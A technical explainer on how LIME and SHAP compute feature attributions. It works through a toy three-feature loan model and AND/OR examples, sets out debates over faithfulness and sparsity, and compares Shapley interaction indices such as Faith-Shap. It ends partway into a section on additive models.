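# Faithfulness and sparsity of LIME and SHAP feature attributions

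## How LIME and SHAP produce their scores

LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each takes a trained model and one input, and returns a number for every feature of that input or for a selected subset. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a column in a table of loan applicants or a word in a document. The number is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if the feature lowered it. Researchers call this set of numbers a feature attribution.

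Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* for doctors and others who must act on a model's output without being able to understand the model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) connected LIME to the Shapley value, an older idea from game theory, and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

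Critics of LIME and SHAP have two persistent complaints. The first is that the scores estimate how important a feature was but do not describe what the model computes, especially when features interact. The second is that the scores spread a decision over more features than it depends on. Judging either complaint requires knowing how the scores are calculated, and for a small enough model the calculation can be done by hand.

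### A loan model with three features

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, give a toy example of a lender whose model uses housing, loan amount and education to classify applicants as high or low credit risk. The model rates one applicant as high risk, a renter who wants more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference point for comparison is a typical applicant with a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree, whom the model rates as low risk.

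If each of the three features can take either the applicant's value or the reference value, there are eight possible applicants. In the example, the risk is high if the loan is large, or if the person both rents and has only a high-school education. If we write 1 for high risk and 0 for low, the applicant scores 1 and the reference point scores 0. An attribution is meant to express how much each feature contributed to that difference.

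*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, distinguishes how much each feature contributed to a single prediction from how the model works as a whole and from what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature. Most attribution methods measure contributions relative to a chosen reference. Interpreting those contributions causally requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

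This applicant's large loan is enough for a high rating, and so is the combination of renting and having a high-school education. The rule doesn't determine how much of the rating to attribute to each, so LIME and SHAP use different conventions to divide it.

### LIME: a linear model fitted near one input

LIME sends altered inputs to the model, records the outputs, and fits a simple surrogate model, usually a linear one, to the results. It does not use the model's internal workings.

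LIME first represents the input as a list of features that can be on or off. In a text, each feature is a word, which is either present or deleted. In an image, each is a patch of similar pixels, which is either left alone or greyed out. In the loan table, "on" can mean the applicant's own value and "off" the reference value. LIME then makes many altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many features to leave on, then which ones, and queries the model for the output. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Finally, it picks a handful of features, fits a weighted linear regression on those alone, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

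Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole thing as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the model, $\xi(x)$ is the explanation, and $g$ is a surrogate from the family of candidates $G$. Each altered copy of the input is represented both as a binary vector $z'$ and as an input $z$ that the model can process. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ sums the squared differences between the model's outputs and the surrogate's, each multiplied by the proximity weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls as distance grows. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. In the paper, it is zero if the surrogate has at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, which makes $K$ a hard limit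 on the number of features.

Finding the best $K$ features would take too long, so LIME approximates them with the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that holds most coefficients at exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until $K$ features have nonzero coefficients, then discards those coefficients and refits the $K$ features by least squares. The LIME paper sets $K$ to 10 in its simulated experiments and to 6 in one of its tests with people.

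If LIME queries all eight combinations for the loan applicant once and multiplies each copy's weight by a quarter for every feature switched off, a linear fit with a constant term gives loan amount 0.36, housing 0.16 and education 0.16. (Euclidean distance between the rows of switches, with $\sigma^2$ at about 0.72, gives this weighting.) With $K$ set to 1, LIME returns only loan amount, still at 0.36. If the kernel is so wide that all eight copies count equally, the three scores become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, even though the model and the applicant are unchanged.

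Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They add that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing that figure to the user.

### Shapley values

SHAP is based on the problem of dividing a sum of money among the players who earned it together, according to what each contributed. A player's contribution depends on who is already there. In the solution Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, the players join one at a time, and each player's share is the average amount the total rises when they join, taken over every possible order.

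For a prediction, the players are the features. A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. In the running case the unknown features simply take their reference values; SHAP software often averages over a sample of background data instead, a choice that can change the scores. With $d$ features, numbered in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

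$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features.

Two features make this easy to follow. Suppose the applicant had asked for a small loan, so that only housing and education differ from the reference point. The model now gives 1 when the person rents and has only a high-school education, and 0 otherwise. There are two orders. If housing comes first, the output stays at 0, and education then lifts it to 1. If education comes first, housing gets the credit. So

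$$\phi_{\text{housing}}=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\,(1-0)=\tfrac12$$

and education receives one half as well. Sarpong and Commey work the same case as the product $x_1x_2$ and describe the result as an interaction split evenly. No applicant exists for whom renting alone adds half a unit of risk: it adds either nothing or everything, depending on education.

Shapley's rule has four properties, and he proved that no other rule has all of them:

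- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the reference output. The literature also calls this efficiency or local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features receive equal scores.
- The null-feature property: a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is known, scores zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

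The proof that Shapley values are unique also gives a way to calculate them. It uses simple games that have value 1 if all members of some set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Any feature outside $T$ is a null feature and gets 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function that starts at zero is a weighted sum of such games, so by linearity each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those games. The full loan model, with the large loan restored, is a game for loan amount alone, plus a game for housing and education, minus a game for all three. Without the subtraction, an applicant with every risk factor would count twice. Loan amount therefore gets $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$, and housing and education get $\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ each.

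Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. They require local accuracy, zero scores for features missing from the input, and consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Exact calculation requires evaluating the value function for all $2^d$ sets of features, which takes eight queries for the lender's model and more than a billion for a model with thirty features.

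KernelSHAP turns the task into a regression. Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME's linear surrogate and the Shapley values have the same additive form, a constant plus one number for every feature that is switched on:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i$$

They then worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The answer is to drop the complexity penalty $\Omega$ and to replace the proximity kernel with

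$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ counts the features switched on. For the copy with everything off and the copy with everything on, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. In effect the surrogate must match the model exactly at both ends, and the second of these constraints is completeness.

With three features, the six copies in between all carry the same weight, 1/3, so the fit only has to minimize the sum of squared errors. Housing and education are interchangeable, so they share a score, $h$, and completeness makes the score for loan amount $1-2h$. The squared errors over the six copies add up to $12h^2-4h+1$, which is smallest at $h=1/6$, the same as the Shapley value.

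In models with more features, KernelSHAP's weights differ greatly from LIME's. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a copy that keeps one feature the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and seventy times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME gives most weight to copies that resemble the applicant, while KernelSHAP weights copies that resemble the reference point just as heavily, so it is "local" only in a loose sense.

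| Weighting of the altered copies | Loan amount | Housing | Education | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow kernel (a quarter per feature removed) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| LIME, very wide kernel (all copies equal) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

All three sets of scores rank loan amount first and tie the other two features. Only KernelSHAP's scores add up to 1, the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference point (the table shows rounded scores). On real models, KernelSHAP queries only a sample of the possible copies, so its scores estimate the Shapley values.

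TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) first describes a slow version, which walks down each tree to find the output when only some features are known. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the feature's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. Repeating this for every subset of $d$ features takes time proportional to $TL2^d$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each. The fast version makes a single pass, tracking the proportion of all subsets that go down each branch. It tracks each subset size separately because the Shapley weights depend on size. This cuts the time to the order of $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg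 and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Because Shapley values are linear, the scores for a sum of trees are the sums of the scores for each tree. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later removed one factor of $D$ from the running time.

Sarpong and Commey place KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP in a Shapley family and LIME in a perturbation family. Their other two families use the model's gradients, either along a path from a reference input or in a single backward pass. They say the methods differ in the choice of value function, reference, path, distribution of altered inputs, and rule for passing credit back through a network. When two methods that differ in these choices give different scores for the same prediction, the difference reflects the choices and gives no information about the model. The table above is a small example, since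 only the weights differ between its rows.

### Faithful to what?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

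On this view, asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model. Some of the early evidence for SHAP was of this kind. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online workers a small decision tree in which the risk of a disease rises from an average of 20 to 80 when a patient has both fever and cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer. This result is about plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg list the 2017 SHAP paper among works that conflate plausibility with faithfulness.

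An explanation can be faithful to a model's outputs, meaning that it correctly conveys how the prediction responds when the input changes, or to the model's internal computation, the steps by which it arrives at the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME locally faithful in the first sense, meaning that it agrees with the model's behaviour near the input. In their own test, they trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME identified over 90 per cent of those features. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the features a model uses, at least when its limit of ten features suits the model. The test did not establish whether the sizes of the scores are right or examine how the classifiers combined the features.

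The loan rule shows how much the two meanings can differ. A bank could program it as stated, with one condition for the large loan and another for the combination of renting and a high-school education. It could also give two points for a large loan, one for renting and one for stopping at high school, and assign a high rating at two points or more. Both programs produce the same ratings for all eight applicants, but the first tests for a combination and the second compares a sum with a threshold. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the outputs, so they give both programs identical scores, which cannot describe both computations.

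Researchers often count this indifference as a merit and call it implementation invariance. It is a merit if faithfulness concerns outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The problem would not arise if this were true. They leave the merits of that assumption open, but the two loan programs are a counterexample to it. They also find that every heat-map of important inputs assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. The loan model violates this assumption because the contribution of renting depends on education.

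The version of TreeSHAP that relies on training counts along the branches is not implementation invariant, although Sarpong and Commey credit TreeSHAP with that property without qualification. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function but for which this version ranks two features in opposite order. Even so, the scores hardly describe how a tree reaches its prediction, since the tree's structure affects them only through the averages that the method takes over unknown features.

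Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as an open validation problem, because researchers can only test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that strict faithfulness is probably impossible for any method, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs. Calling LIME or SHAP unfaithful therefore means little without specifying what their scores are supposed to reflect.

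### Three counts behind the word "sparse"

An explanation is sparse if it involves few features, and people use the word for at least three different counts.

The number of features returned depends on the tool and its settings. LIME returns at most $K$ features. SHAP computes a score for every feature, though a chart may show only the largest scores.

The number of features with non-zero scores also depends on the model. If the lender adds a fourth column that the rule ignores, such as a telephone number, that column's exact Shapley value is zero by the null-feature property, so SHAP returns four scores, three of which are non-zero. A regression on a random sample of copies may give the telephone number a small score by chance.

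Sun and colleagues define the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV−, as the smallest number of features that must move to their reference values before a positive prediction turns negative. It depends on the model, the applicant and the reference point, but not on the attribution method. For the loan applicant it is 2. A smaller loan alone is not enough, since the person still rents and has only a high-school education. Changing housing or education while the loan stays large is not enough either. A smaller loan together with either of the other changes brings the rating down to low.

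The number of features in an explanation can be higher or lower than the number that must change to alter the rating. SHAP gives this applicant three non-zero scores, although two changes would be enough to alter the rating. LIME, when limited to one feature, gives only loan amount, and changing that alone doesn't alter the rating. The size of the model doesn't determine any of these counts. Sun and colleagues distinguish the sparsity of a whole model, such as its number of terms, from the sparsity of a single decision, and a model with hundreds of terms can still turn someone down for one reason.

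## Why an importance score is not the model's computation

The criticism that LIME and SHAP do not describe what a model computes is part of a wider argument about models too complicated for people to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules, instead of attaching explanations to complicated ones. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model, built after the first to reproduce most of its behaviour.

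*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) makes this complaint about LIME and SHAP in a single sentence on earlier work, which cites both among methods that estimate feature importance and are "not necessarily faithful to the model". The paper gives no argument for this there, so the support for it has to come from Rudin's earlier paper, which makes several separate claims. Some of them fit LIME and SHAP better than others.

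### The claims in Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.

This is correct for a stand-in that covers the whole model. If a short rule gives every applicant the same rating as a neural network, the bank can use the rule instead. But LIME and SHAP each fit a surrogate to one prediction, and even a perfect surrogate for one applicant would give no rating for the next. A statement about one decision can also be exactly true without describing the whole model. In the loan example, it is true that the rating stays high at this loan amount whatever the person's housing and education, but this leaves out the half of the rule about renters who stopped at high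 school. So the dilemma shows that a simple explanation must be incomplete, but it doesn't show that an explanation of a single prediction must be wrong.

Rudin also argues that partial agreement is not good enough. A stand-in that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who cannot tell which ones cannot rely on it in any. SHAP avoids this problem at the input it explains, because completeness makes its scores add up to exactly that prediction. LIME can disagree with the model there, although its user can measure the fit. But agreement on the total is a weak test, because any division of the right total among the features passes it, even an arbitrary one.

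Rudin gives more weight to the possibility that a stand-in model matches the original model's outputs by using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race to COMPAS's scores, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and that COMPAS seems to be non-linear. A stand-in could therefore predict COMPAS's scores from race even if COMPAS never used race.

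Fidelity is usually defined as how accurately an interpretable model reproduces a black box's outputs, as in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018). A rule about race could have high fidelity by this definition and still misdescribe how COMPAS works.

LIME and SHAP are less prone to this mistake than ProPublica's regression because both run the model itself on altered inputs. If the model does not take race as an input, there is no race feature to score. If race is a column that the model ignores, its exact Shapley value against a fixed reference point is zero, though it can be nonzero when a method uses correlations to fill in absent features. Still, no method that uses only the ratings can determine which of the lender's two possible programs is running.

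Rudin's last claim is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image matter to a classifier but not how the classifier uses them. She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog that look almost the same, though one explains the label "Siberian husky" and the other the label "transverse flute". She suggests that researchers call such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

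LIME and SHAP give more information than a saliency map because their scores have signs and sizes that a user can compare. We can determine with a small calculation whether those scores describe how the model uses its features.

### Three functions with the same Shapley values

Three models each take two features, each of which is 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 only if both features are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and the third model outputs the mean of the two features. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). All three models output 1 for the input and 0 for the reference point.

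For AND, the feature added second gets all the credit, as with housing and education when the loan is small. For OR, the feature added first gets it. For the mean, each feature contributes 1/2 in either order. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2 in all three models.

When one feature goes back to 0, however, AND drops to 0, OR stays at 1, and the mean drops to 1/2. The score of 1/2 therefore matches the effect of removing the feature for the mean, but is too low for AND and too high for OR. Bringing the output down to 0 takes one change for AND and two for OR, so the models also differ in what Sun and colleagues call SEV−.

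LIME does better on this example. Suppose it queries all four combinations and gives weight 1 to the original, 1/2 to each copy with one feature removed and 1/4 to the copy with both removed. The two features are interchangeable, so they share a coefficient $b$, and the fit depends only on $k$, the number of features switched on. The total weights for $k=2$, $1$ and $0$ are 1, 1 and 1/4. The weighted average of $k$ is 4/3, and the weighted squared deviations from it happen to add up to exactly 1. The least-squares slope is then

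$$b=\sum_k w_k\left(k-\tfrac43\right)f_k$$

where $w_k$ is the total weight and $f_k$ the model's output with $k$ features on. For AND only $k=2$ contributes, and $b=\tfrac23$. For OR, $k=1$ contributes as well, and $b=\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$. For the mean, $b=\tfrac23-\tfrac16=\tfrac12$.

| | AND | OR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both features at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one feature set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
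| Shapley value of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME coefficient of each feature | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| LIME's weighted R² | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row gives the share of the outputs' variation that the linear surrogate reproduces, with each copy weighted as in the fit. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

The coefficients differ because LIME gives more weight to copies that keep the other feature. In this fit, those copies carry two thirds of the total weight. A feature of AND affects the output only when the other is present, so its coefficient is 2/3, while a feature of OR affects the output only when the other is absent, so its coefficient is 1/3. If the kernel is so wide that all four copies count equally, the coefficient is 1/2 for all three models. R² is then 2/3 for both AND and OR, so it can't be used to distinguish them either.

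Even with the narrower kernel, the coefficients do not identify the function. A model that added 2/3 for each feature would get the same coefficients as AND, and only the R² would differ. The surrogate has one term per feature and no term for the two together, so it can only approximate AND with a linear function. That function gives 8/9 when both features are on, 2/9 when one is, and −4/9 when neither is, although AND never outputs a negative number. A reader can tell from the R² of 0.8 that the linear description is missing something, but not that the missing part is a combination of two features.

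This calculation supports Rudin's claim about missing detail for a model with two features, the fewest that can interact. Different functions can have identical Shapley values, so the values don't determine the function. Impossibility theorems extend this point to much larger models.

### How much of a model the scores convey

If the interactions between features are weak, we can still learn a lot about a model from scores that leave them out. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tried to measure how much in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reasoned that if scores describe how a model uses its features, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the scores.

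They computed scores for many training inputs, plotted each feature's scores against its values, averaged the scores within 20 bins, and joined the averages into a curve. To predict the model's output for a new input, they read each feature's curve at the input's value for that feature and added the readings to a constant. They fitted nothing else, because a flexible learning algorithm might put back information that the scores had lost. They ran this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model and 20 random splits of each dataset.

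On inputs held out from both the model and the explanations, the predictor built from SHAP scores reproduced the model's outputs with an R² of 0.798, and the one built from LIME scores reached 0.540. LIME's curves were too shallow because the software shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Rescaling each curve raised LIME's R² to 0.762 and SHAP's to 0.823. The scores are far from arbitrary. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the R² fell to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average.

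In one control, however, they applied the same binning to the model's own predictions, without any attribution method, and rescaled the resulting curves. These curves reached an R² of 0.781, so using SHAP scores raised R² by only about 0.04 over simple averages of the predictions.

They also compared how well different predictors recovered the true outcomes on the classification datasets. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

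| Predictor of the true outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black-box models, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP scores | 0.895 |
| Linear model on the raw features | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME scores | 0.845 |

The additive model is a sum of one curve per feature, and people can read it directly. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap between it and the black boxes to interactions, which no sum of single-feature curves can express. They prove that when features are independent, the best additive approximation uses, for each feature, the average prediction at each of its values, and the variation it misses is exactly the part due to interactions. Features in real data are rarely independent, so interactions are a plausible but unmeasured explanation for the gap on the 13 datasets.

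Selbæk and Hammer think their results lean against Rudin, since the black boxes were the most accurate and the SHAP scores conveyed nearly as much as the readable model did. The same results also support her, because a lender satisfied with SHAP's curves as a description could use the additive model instead, lose 0.017 of AUC, and have a description that is exact by construction. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's gain over the additive model to interactions, which the SHAP scores do not convey.

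People can also read models that aren't additive. Rudin's preferred models include rule lists, which can state a combination of features explicitly. She denies that readable models generally lose accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. In another, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. An average gap of 0.017 on one set of benchmarks suggests that banning interactions makes predictions somewhat worse, but it doesn't refute her claim.

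The test has another limit, which is that Selbæk and Hammer measured how well thousands of pooled scores summarise a model. A model could do well on that measure even if one applicant's scores misled that applicant. With AND, a person whose features are both 1 gets scores of 1/2 and 1/2, while a person with only the first feature gets 0 and 0. The difference between their scores for the first feature is a sign of the interaction, and averaging within bins removes it.

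### Faithful to which claim?

Defenders of attributions can accept the AND/OR calculation and still deny that the scores are unfaithful. A town's average income is a true fact about the town, even though many other towns with quite different income distributions share it. Similarly, a feature of AND contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, and 1/2 is the average of those contributions. The score is misleading only when someone reads it as the effect of removing the feature.

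Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) generalise this reply in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, arguing that "faithful" is incompletely specified. Researchers agree that a faithful explanation represents the model's behaviour accurately, but accuracy requires a definite claim to check, and a list of scores does not come with one. A user might take the scores as forecasts of how the output will change, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out a few features that matter.

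To show where the disagreement lies, they rewrite eight published tests of faithfulness in a common form. Each test specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. For example, the comprehensiveness test deletes the features that an explanation selects, and a large fall in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour. The sufficiency test keeps only those features, and a small fall counts in its favour.

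These two tests give opposite results for both AND and OR. Suppose an explanation selects only the first feature. For AND, deleting that feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so the explanation passes on comprehensiveness. Keeping only that feature also gives 0, so the explanation fails on sufficiency. For OR, it fails on comprehensiveness and passes on sufficiency. A third test checks whether the scores predict changes in output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for, because better measurement would not remove the conflict.

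This answers critics who call attributions unfaithful without saying what the scores should have predicted. It answers Rudin's point about stand-ins that reach the right output in a different way less well. All eight tests compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so they would give identical results for the lender's two programs. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that one could require explanations to match the model's internal computation, but they treat this as a competing definition of faithfulness and do not adopt it.

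Their main case comes from consumer credit. A US lender that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official commentary on the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which is the detail that Rudin finds missing from explanations.

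Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons for denying an applicant, with an approved applicant's profile as the reference point. The procedure groups related features into factors, divides the gap between the two applicants' scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), though neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values for the four factors are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, respectively, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the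 log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking each factor instead by the effect of correcting it alone fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place because of the other, so neither gets any credit for it. The first applicant's factors interact like AND and the second's like OR, and neither way of ranking single factors handles both.

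They do not settle which of the two rankings to use. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone better serves the purpose of helping applicants find errors and improve their position. The reference point is easier to choose, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short of approval, which favours a reference near the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers allow that choice, but their example uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

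### Giving interactions their own terms

Both applicants cause trouble because a single number per factor has to represent an effect that two factors have together. An interaction index gives such an effect a number of its own. For two features $i$ and $j$, the basic ingredient is the discrete derivative

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

where $v$ is the value function and $T$ is the set of other features already present. It measures how much more the two features add together than they add separately. A positive value means that they reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they overlap.

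When there are only two features, $T$ is empty and the derivative is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the mean. If each feature's own term is what it adds to the reference point by itself, the three models get these terms for the first feature, the second feature and the pair:

- AND: 0, 0, 1
- OR: 1, 1, −1
- Mean: 1/2, 1/2, 0

These terms make the models easy to tell apart, and adding up the terms for whichever features are present also reproduces every output exactly. For the applicant with the short credit history, the same method gives 0 each to credit history and credit use alone, 4 to the pair together, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries, so the joint effect is the largest.

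An index that stops at pairs needs a convention for effects that involve three or more features. The loan model has such an effect among loan amount, housing and education. Its Möbius transform gives each set of features the part of the set's value that its smaller subsets do not account for. These values are the weights of the simple games that make up the model: 1 for loan amount, 1 for housing and education together, and −1 for all three. An explanation limited to pairs has to assign the −1 to single features or pairs.

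Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that several indices satisfy the natural extensions of linearity, symmetry, the null-feature property and completeness to interactions, so Shapley's properties no longer determine a unique answer. Earlier researchers therefore added further conditions. The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values and adds terms for pairs, so its terms no longer add up to the difference in output. The Shapley-Taylor index restores completeness, but assigns every effect involving more features than its highest-order terms cover to those terms.

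Faith-Shap instead extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It chooses terms $I_S$ for all sets of up to $\ell$ features to minimise

$$\sum_{T\subseteq N} w_T\Bigl(v(T)-\sum_{S\subseteq T,\;|S|\le \ell} I_S\Bigr)^2$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $w_T$ is the weight on each set. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index both solves a regression of this form and has the four extended properties. With $\ell=1$ it returns the ordinary Shapley values. For the loan model with $\ell=2$, the indices work out as follows.

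| Index | Loan amount | Housing | Education | Housing and education | Loan and housing | Loan and education | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | none | none | none | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 7/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

All three interaction indices show that housing and education reinforce each other, and that a large loan overlaps with each of them. The Shapley values don't show this. If a user predicts the ratings of the six in-between applicants by adding up terms, the squared errors total 2/3 for the Shapley values, 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap. The largest error with Shapley values is for the renter with a high-school education and a small loan. The model rates this applicant 1, while the prediction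 is 1/3 with Shapley values and 5/6 with Faith-Shap.

The table also shows the disadvantages. The sizes of the terms still depend on a convention, as they did for single features, and there are more conventions to choose from. Individual terms are harder to interpret. Faith-Shap gives loan amount 7/6, which is more than the whole difference between the applicant and the reference point, because other terms offset part of it.

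Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, made it faster by splitting Faith-Shap into the Möbius transform and a correction that passes the effects of larger groups down to smaller sets. The correction depends only on the sizes of the sets, so their algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep two running counts. For a credit dataset with 20 features and terms of up to three features, it took about 8 seconds. An existing exact program ran out of memory, and a direct implementation of the formula took more than an hour. TT-FSI still needs the model's output for every set of features, more than a million in this case, and Kim and Lee put its practical limit at about 25 features.

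Interaction terms do not remove Rudin's objection about computation, because the lender's two programs have the same outputs and therefore the same terms at every order. The terms do improve the description of how the output responds to the features, but they also make it longer. A model with 23 features has 23 single terms and 253 pairs, or 276 terms in all, and triples bring the total to 2,047. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once.

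Most of those terms may be zero, but leaving out the terms for larger groups of features can make an explanation longer. The loan model's full Möbius transform reproduces all eight ratings with three non-zero terms. Faith-Shap, limited to pairs, needs six terms and still gets six of the ratings slightly wrong.

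## What has been proved about Shapley attributions

Interactions cause much of the trouble with Shapley values, but not all of it. Shapley values do recover something exactly when a model has no interactions, yet the best-known negative theorem about them can be proved using only such models.

### Exact recovery in additive models

The output of an additive model is a sum of one term per feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Adding feature $j$ to a set of known features then changes the output by the same amount whatever else is in the set. Every order gives the same contribution, and the Shapley value is

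$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

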